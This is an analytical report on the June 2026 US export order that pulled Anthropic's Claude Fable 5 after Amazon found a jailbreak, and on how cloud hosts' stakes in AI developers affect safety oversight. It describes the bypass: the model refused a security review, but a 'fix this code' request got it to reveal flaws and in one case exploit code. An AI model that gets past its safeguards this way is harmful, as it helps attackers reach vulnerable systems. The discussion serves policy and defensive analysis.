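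Amazon's researchers had found one by June 11. The company promptly told Anthropic, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call already scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

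Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes the contact sound more deliberate. In that account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Nobody has publicly identified the other companies or explained what they reported.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 pm they set the 90-minute deadline, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details, a source at Anthropic told Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic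 AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that President Trump approved the restrictions.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived almost three hours after the deadline. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

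### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Under the deemed-export rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows a restricted design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the design to India. The rule doesn't apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

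The letter applied the same idea to AI models. Neither a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office nor a British accountant in Ohio could use Fable without a license. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many of the people affected were in the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

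The cloud companies could hardly have screened users by nationality any better. When an insurer's software sends a claims file to Claude on Bedrock, Amazon can tell which account sent it and who pays the bill, but not whether the person using the software is a US citizen, a permanent resident or neither. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests may also come from autonomous agents, internal tools and other products with a model built in. To comply, a cloud company would have needed proof of nationality from its customers' employees, and sometimes from its customers' customers.

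The main exception would have been customers that already track their employees' nationality, such as weapons makers that handle material covered by arms-export rules. AWS runs its GovCloud region for this kind of work and began offering a later version, Fable 5.1, there in September (AWS, 2026). If Fable had been available in GovCloud in June, an exemption for that region might have been workable, but it would have helped few of Fable's users.

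Hosts are much better at sorting customers by organization. The partial release on June 26 worked this way, using a government-approved list of companies and agencies. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a September program that also verifies organizations before relaxing Claude's cybersecurity limits. If the June 12 letter had allowed access for approved American organizations, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably have kept at least some of them connected.

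The cloud hosts only helped with the shutdown. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which binds the company that receives it. But Amazon ran the Bedrock servers, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to turn the models off. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a record of AWS's status notices, shows that the request covered all users in all regions. AWS announced the request about four hours after Anthropic received the letter, which suggests that a host can carry out a complete withdrawal quickly once the developer asks for one.

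The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that other countries can unplug infrastructure they control. Even some supporters of export controls objected. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reported that Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. Anthropic might also have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

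### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has not published its report. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, has given the most detailed public description of it. Anthropic showed her the report, and she wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

The researchers collected open-source software with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They gave this code to Fable, Mythos and an Opus model and asked them to review its security. Fable refused, but when the researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", it produced corrected versions. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned the results into scripts that tested whether the corrections worked.

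A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so asking for a fix also reveals where the flaw is. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a very long name. The fix limits the name's length, and a test script enters a long name to confirm that the program keeps running. An attacker could use the same script to crash the system of a company that hasn't installed the fix. Taking control of the system would usually require more work.

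Moussouris argued that Fable had done what defenders need it to do, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", but this has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

Anthropic's own account is slightly less favorable to Fable. The company acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, not just a test of a repair. But Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Several less capable models could also find the other flaws in the report.

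These tests are good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but a government laboratory that had the report could repeat the tests fairly easily.

They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the researchers used known and planted flaws, which other models could find too. If "fix this code" also worked on software with subtle, undiscovered flaws, Fable might find some that no other public model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the public accounts don't describe a test designed to look for them. This is the best argument for the government's caution, because the same gap in safeguards matters more in a stronger model.

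About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's strongest models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The signatories work at companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, so they are well placed to judge what defenders need. Moussouris also signed, but the others had apparently not read Amazon's report, so their letter adds little to her account of what the report showed.

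Officials have published much less. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but he did not release the evidence. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't consider other models to be national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

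This explains why the government treated Anthropic differently, but not why a minor jailbreak justified a recall. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that in April the UK's institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It also reports that the institute had developed a jailbreak for Fable within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in the document it published with the model, so the news that someone could get past Fable's safeguards should not have surprised anyone who had read it.

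Officials may have had other reasons for the order. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release, during the dispute over who should have access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan summarized the same report differently, describing a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. Neither Albergotti nor Nolan explains where the suspicion came from, and Anthropic said officials never raised it in conversations about the jailbreak.

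### Whether Anthropic refused to act

According to Sacks, Amodei dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Another source said Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic released Fable knowing a jailbreak could happen. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

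Both sides could be partly right. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily and argued that the finding was minor, but that doesn't mean it refused to work on a fix. Retraining a classifier takes longer than the 90 minutes it was given, so it had little choice except withdrawal. But it could have offered to suspend Fable for a few days while both sides studied the report, and one source told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

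The two sides also disagree about what the government had agreed to before the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable. An earlier Axios source said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Officials accused the company of failing to "honor" a June 2 presidential order on AI and cybersecurity. But that order only told agencies to set up a voluntary system for sharing models before release, and Anthropic launched Fable a week after the order.

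### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department can use "is informed" letters to require a license immediately, without publishing a rule or taking comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one as broadly as it did in the June 2026 order.

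Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter's legal citations did not match the order's scope. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to all foreign nationals. He did not explain how Fable or Mythos would help such users. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

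A more basic question is whether using an AI model counts as receiving an export. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but they never see the model's weights. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

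The government could answer that enough prompts do reveal the technology, because another company can use the answers for distillation. The Harvard essay rejects this by comparing a model with ordinary software. The deemed-export definition excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make an answer from Fable a release.

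Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government and considered its authority plausible. The weights are the easiest part of a model to control as technology. But they stay on the servers, so restricting them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of Fable's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. To ban all foreign access on that basis, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

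The Harvard essay replies that the letter named the models themselves, not particular answers. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not cover chatbot users. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called its legal ground "very shaky" and raised possible free-speech problems. On this reading, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving the public, but it would have risked criminal penalties if a court disagreed. Anthropic itself described the letter as an order to suspend all foreign access.

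The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, a week before the controls ended. In the November rule, the department's export bureau controlled shipments of chips but not their rental. That rule fits the critics' reading of the law better than the June letter does.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported him saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. He does not appear to have said what CAISI had found by June 12.

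### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff traveled to Washington that weekend. The talks reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16, but two days later Politico reported that the sides were negotiating a deal. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, Fable might give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different wording.

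Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore still get a useful answer, unless Opus's own safeguards prevent it. The classifier would make a difference mainly for difficult flaws that Fable can find and Opus can't.

The classifier hurts ordinary programmers because it blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised one reseller's customers to set up a second model to answer when Fable would not. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. These complaints partly support Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, but they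 don't measure how much useful work the classifier blocks.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the emergency order. CAISI might still have thought that an unusually capable model needed even better ones.

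Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and agreed to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

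These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown it could take a model off the market in an afternoon. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June 2 order. OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes that preview as mandatory.

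Anthropic restored Fable on its own products on July 1 and promised that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms would follow "as quickly as possible". The model seems to have returned to Amazon Bedrock at about the same time. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese reseller Classmethod, records a successful request at 2:50 am Eastern that day, although some other ways of reaching the model on Bedrock still failed.

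### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic called the jailbreak minor and Sacks compared it to a weapon, but they had no common standard for judging how serious it was. As part of the settlement, Anthropic began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the standard with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

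In July, Anthropic published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The table also shows how the criteria might apply to Amazon's technique, based on public descriptions.

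| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | None, if Anthropic's tests are representative |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or tasks | It worked on several flaws, but its limits are unknown |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | A simple request, followed by manual steps |
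| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique | Very easy since Moussouris published the wording |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0, however easy the technique is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then could have been very serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

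This scale is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it would not have settled the June dispute by itself. Anthropic would have given Amazon's technique a zero for capability gain because weaker models produced the same results. An official who thought the technique might reveal harder-to-find flaws would have given it a higher score, and the other three criteria would then have raised the total. The scale would at least have shown them that they needed to test Fable on difficult code that other models had failed to analyze.

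Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to downplay an inconvenient finding, although the developer could still give capability gain a low score at the start. CNAS proposed similar criteria but wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency, which don't earn money from the model, to reproduce and assess each jailbreak.

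Anthropic asked for comments on the draft and opened a program for researchers to report Fable jailbreaks. It also promised to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, and to begin countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. There is no public sign that the government or another developer has formally adopted the scale since July.

### Amazon's part in the order

Accounts conflict on why Amazon was testing Fable. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Herrera and Nolan describe Amazon's researchers testing it and Jassy raising the results almost by chance, which suggests that the company acted on its own. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice about security risks. That statement fits the Politico source's account slightly better but is too general to confirm it.

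Amazon was well qualified to test Fable. As a Glasswing partner it could compare Fable with Mythos, and as a cloud company it employs many people who defend large systems. Its warning also went against some of its financial interests, which a government order against Anthropic's best models could harm. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

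Amazon also sells competing models, including its own, so it could gain when a rival's product went offline. This is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of a plan. According to the people familiar with Amazon, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models, which would make it less likely that he was singling out Anthropic. When AWS announced the shutdown, it encouraged customers to keep using Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

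It is harder to defend how little Amazon had to explain. Its warning helped take a product away from customers around the world, but Amazon published neither the report nor its reasons for going to the government. Once the order was in force, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations, although it later helped Anthropic review the evidence. A British hospital that lost Fable had no way to learn what Amazon had told Bessent or to challenge it.

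Amazon also seems not to have used its own power as a host, since AWS's notice attributes Fable's removal to Anthropic's request on Friday night. If Amazon thought the jailbreak was urgent enough to discuss with the treasury secretary, it could have suspended Fable on Bedrock while Anthropic worked on a fix. That would not have stopped an attacker from using Fable elsewhere, but it would have shown that Amazon was willing to bear some of the consequences of its own warning.

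The idea that officials seized on a passing remark is only partly convincing, because Jassy made a second call to Bessent and almost certainly knew about the administration's disputes with Anthropic, including the Pentagon's blacklisting. He may still not have expected export controls. The other companies' calls, the National Security Agency's earlier campaign and Kessler's testimony suggest that the government had more than Amazon's account to rely on, though Kessler had an obvious reason to play down the call.

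The order most likely came about because Amazon reported a genuine but limited finding to an administration that already distrusted Anthropic. Telling the government was reasonable, since Amazon had informed Anthropic and couldn't be sure how seriously Anthropic would take the problem. But Jassy told senior politicians before government experts had publicly established how serious the jailbreak was. CNAS's proposed process would have sent the report first to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which could have tested "fix this code" on other models before anyone set a deadline.

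## Microsoft, OpenAI and the effects of investing in the models one hosts

When Amazon's chief executive warned US officials about Claude Fable 5, his company owned part of Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models and rented it computers. Such a tie could help safety, because an investor may learn of problems early and have enough influence to get them fixed. It could also give the host a reason to keep quiet about them. Microsoft's tie with OpenAI dates from 2019, earlier than Amazon's or Google's with Anthropic.

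### From one cloud to several

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. SiliconANGLE (2026) dates the exclusivity from 2023, when Microsoft invested far more, but OpenAI had already used the word "exclusive" in its 2019 announcement. The companies then loosened the arrangement in stages, with separate terms for which computers OpenAI could use and which clouds could sell its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models.

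| Period | Where OpenAI could get computing power | Which clouds could sell its API |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Azure | Azure |
| From January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Azure |
| From October 2025 | Anywhere | Azure, with an exception for US national security customers |
| From April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as "primary cloud partner" | Any |

In the first period, customers could buy OpenAI's models from either Microsoft or OpenAI, but OpenAI's own service also ran on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft could therefore, in principle, have kept a dangerous model off the market, though there is no public sign that it ever tried.

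### The joint safety board

Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models together. Microsoft said in 2023 that they had set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one. They defined levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before "downstream deployment", such as its use in a Microsoft product. The reviewers then examined what the model could do. Microsoft said GPT-4 had gone through this process.

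But Microsoft reportedly gave some users GPT-4 without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, even though OpenAI had advised against it.

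Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made the allegation in the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It then acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The central fact therefore seems reliable, although nobody has shown that the tests harmed anyone.

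The episode counts against the idea that a host will act as a check on a developer, since the developer urged caution and the host skipped the review. OpenAI could do little about this because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and much of its money. A joint board can work only if each company can refuse the other, and in 2022 OpenAI could hardly have threatened to take its models to another cloud.

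### Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they could put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then, but it had no seat on the board and no say in the decision.

Within three days of the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Altman returned within days, under a mostly new board.

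Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so the staff could have resumed their work there. Nadella said of OpenAI in an interview at the time, "We are below them, above them, around them." Microsoft did not bring about Altman's return alone, because many employees had their own reasons to want him back, including loyalty and a planned sale of their shares.

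OpenAI's directors could not sustain their decision to dismiss Altman. A host that rents computers to a developer and can hire its staff has influence beyond any voting rights it holds. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

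That access would continue even after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The October agreement required a panel of independent experts to verify any such declaration. Until the panel did so, OpenAI had to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft and selling its API only through Azure. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

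The panel would have let outsiders make a decision that otherwise belonged to a company with billions of dollars at stake. No similar body reviewed Microsoft's findings about the Israeli defense ministry or Amazon's about Fable. But the panel would have decided the commercial question of when certain payments and exclusive rights should end. The companies did not ask it to judge whether a model was safe to sell.

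Microsoft and OpenAI replaced most of these terms six months later. On April 27, 2026, they announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's license would be non-exclusive, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reported. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, while Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's products (The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*). Because OpenAI's payments end in 2030 and Microsoft's license ends in 2032, the panel appears to have little left to decide.

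Amazon had been waiting for this change since February, when it agreed a partnership with OpenAI. The deal was worth up to $50 billion and led to legal concerns at Microsoft about its exclusive rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. On April 28, AWS began offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock to a limited group of customers, along with the programming tool Codex and a service for running agents. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), AWS head Matt Garman said customers had asked for this "for a really long time".

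### What the hosts own of Anthropic

Anthropic never gave one cloud company the exclusive position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. All three hosts have invested in Anthropic, and its filings before its November 19, 2026 IPO describe the terms of those investments. The table combines figures from the filings, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), with Microsoft's investment as reported by Fortune (2026).

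| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus part of a share purchase at the IPO |
| Share of Anthropic after the IPO | 14.6% | 13.4% | Much smaller |
| Value at the IPO price | $161 billion | $147 billion | Not published |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $44.9 billion |

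Amazon made part of its investment in Anthropic through notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with the $83 the public paid, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Converting all the notes would raise Amazon's stake much higher, to 23.6 percent, although a contractual cap limits conversion. Google's contract capped its stake at 15 percent, according to court documents cited by Fortune.

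Amazon and Google generally cannot vote their shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its business partners mainly hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. The shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

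Cloud providers may have more influence through money. Google has promised Anthropic up to $30 billion more and can tie it to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A developer whose funding depends on such targets could lose some of it by holding back a model it considered unsafe. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, so this pressure is probably weak for now.

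### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff used legal powers to demand internal documents and published a report in January 2025. By then the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC.

FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, shares of the developers' revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' clouds (heise online, *Microsoft, Google*). Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, warned that such deals could lock developers in and "reveal sensitive information" (FTC).

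The report was a study, so it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any changes. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chair a few days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman, August 2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether any of the partnerships counted as a merger it could investigate. British law recognizes several levels of control, and the lowest is "material influence" over a company's policy.

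In September 2024 the CMA decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's British business was too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained actual control. It cautioned that this finding concerned its jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

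The findings on Anthropic are now out of date, since most of Amazon's and Google's money arrived after 2024. None of the authorities examined whether a host would act on a safety problem. But a safety inspector would also want the rights that the FTC worried could harm competition, particularly consultation and access to sensitive information.

### Access to information and reasons to ignore it

Investors seem to learn more than ordinary customers, but holding non-voting shares adds little to this kind of access. Microsoft received OpenAI's models through a license and took part in reviewing them through its seat on the joint board. Both came from contracts that a host could sign without buying shares. Amazon tested Fable's abilities against those of Claude Mythos as a member of Project Glasswing, which also admitted companies with no stake in Anthropic.

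The information Anthropic mentions in its filings is mostly commercial. The company warned investors that the hosts can see its prices and terms on their platforms, and might use what they learn about its operations to compete with it. Amazon and Google both sell their own models. A developer that fears this has a reason to tell its host less, which could make safety problems harder to find.

The hosts could also lose a lot of money if they find a serious safety problem in a model whose developer they have invested in. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private holdings gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, and Anthropic accounted for most of that. A serious public warning about Claude could erase part of such a gain. Khan told Axios that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

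Amazon's warning to officials in June, soon after Anthropic had filed to go public, is the best evidence against this concern. Anthropic's market value rose from $965 billion in June to about $1.5 trillion at the IPO, but Amazon could not have known it would when it gave the warning. But one case can't show how often hosts stay silent, because outsiders don't hear about the problems hosts don't report.

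How tempted a host is to overlook problems with a model it has invested in probably depends on who would be harmed. A flaw that helps criminals attack banks could also hurt Amazon's cloud customers and cause trouble with the government, so Amazon has good reasons to report it. It has less to gain from reporting a profitable customer whose misuse harms strangers. A host might also be quicker to find fault with competitors of a developer it has invested in. Microsoft listed DeepSeek's R1 while investigating DeepSeek on OpenAI's behalf, which is some evidence against that. Amazon and Microsoft have also now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less reason to favor one over the other.

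### What a delisting threat is worth

A host can press a developer to fix a problem by threatening to remove its model from the catalog. The threat is only as strong as the loss that removal would cause. If a developer earns 30 percent of its revenue through one host, and 80 percent of those customers would buy the same model elsewhere, removal costs it the other 20 percent of that revenue, which is 6 percent of its total (0.30 × 0.20).

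The host loses its fee on every sale, including sales to customers who move. According to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Reuters calculated from a draft of Anthropic's filing that Amazon and Google together kept about $351 million of the $2.16 billion that Anthropic's customers spent through them in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar. At this rate, the host in the example would lose fees equal to 4.8 percent of the developer's revenue (0.30 × 0.16), nearly as much as the developer would lose.

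Anthropic's filings allow a more realistic estimate. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and about 44 percent over the first nine months. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026) and $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Anthropic). These figures imply that the marketplaces' share fell to about 40 percent of third-quarter revenue, or $6.8 billion.

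The published figures do not divide these sales among Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose that Amazon handles half of them, or 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that 80 percent of its Claude customers would move. The table shows what delisting would cost at the third quarter's pace of sales.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales | $2.7 billion a year, or 4% of revenue |
| Amazon's fees, at 16 cents per dollar | $2.2 billion a year |
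| Value of Amazon's stake, if Anthropic's value also fell by 4% | $6.4 billion, once |

On these assumptions, Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes delisting Claude far more expensive, because the fall in the value of its stake would equal about three years of lost fees. Microsoft owns much less of Anthropic, so its threat to delist Claude would be more convincing. Some of the customers Microsoft lost might also switch to OpenAI, in which it has a larger stake.

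Anthropic's loss could be even smaller than the table shows, because it pays no marketplace fee when a customer buys directly. Of every $100 that customers spend through the host, Anthropic keeps about $84. If $80 of that spending moved to Anthropic's own service and the other $20 were lost, Anthropic would be only about $4 worse off, before the extra costs of billing and support.

The fee may also have risen. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and that increase alone equals about 35 percent of its marketplace sales in the period. This is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent fee, unless the terms changed or the $2.7 billion includes other payments. At 35 percent, Anthropic would keep $65 of the original $100 and could be better off financially if it were delisted.

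The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that 80 percent of customers would move. Some can't move easily, such as agencies that need Amazon's government cloud. A developer would also lose future sales to the new customers a host brings in. If only half the customers moved, Anthropic's loss in the table would rise from 4 to 10 percent of revenue.

Anthropic could not easily punish a host by moving its computing business elsewhere, because it owes the minimum payments in its cloud contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum owed to Amazon is about $11 billion a year, several times the estimated marketplace fees. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic can end each contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It is not publicly known whether removing Claude from a catalog would count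 as a breach.

A delisting threat works better against a small developer that sells through one host, or when all the hosts act together. If all three hosts dropped Claude and half of their Claude customers moved to Anthropic's own service, Anthropic would lose about 20 percent of its revenue. But competitors that agree to drop a supplier might break competition law, so a joint withdrawal would be legally safer if a government ordered it.

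### Losing the single host's veto

OpenAI's move to Bedrock ended any power Microsoft had to keep an OpenAI model off the market. Microsoft is not known to have used that power for safety reasons. The one public dispute over its exclusive rights, in early 2026, concerned Amazon's deal with OpenAI.

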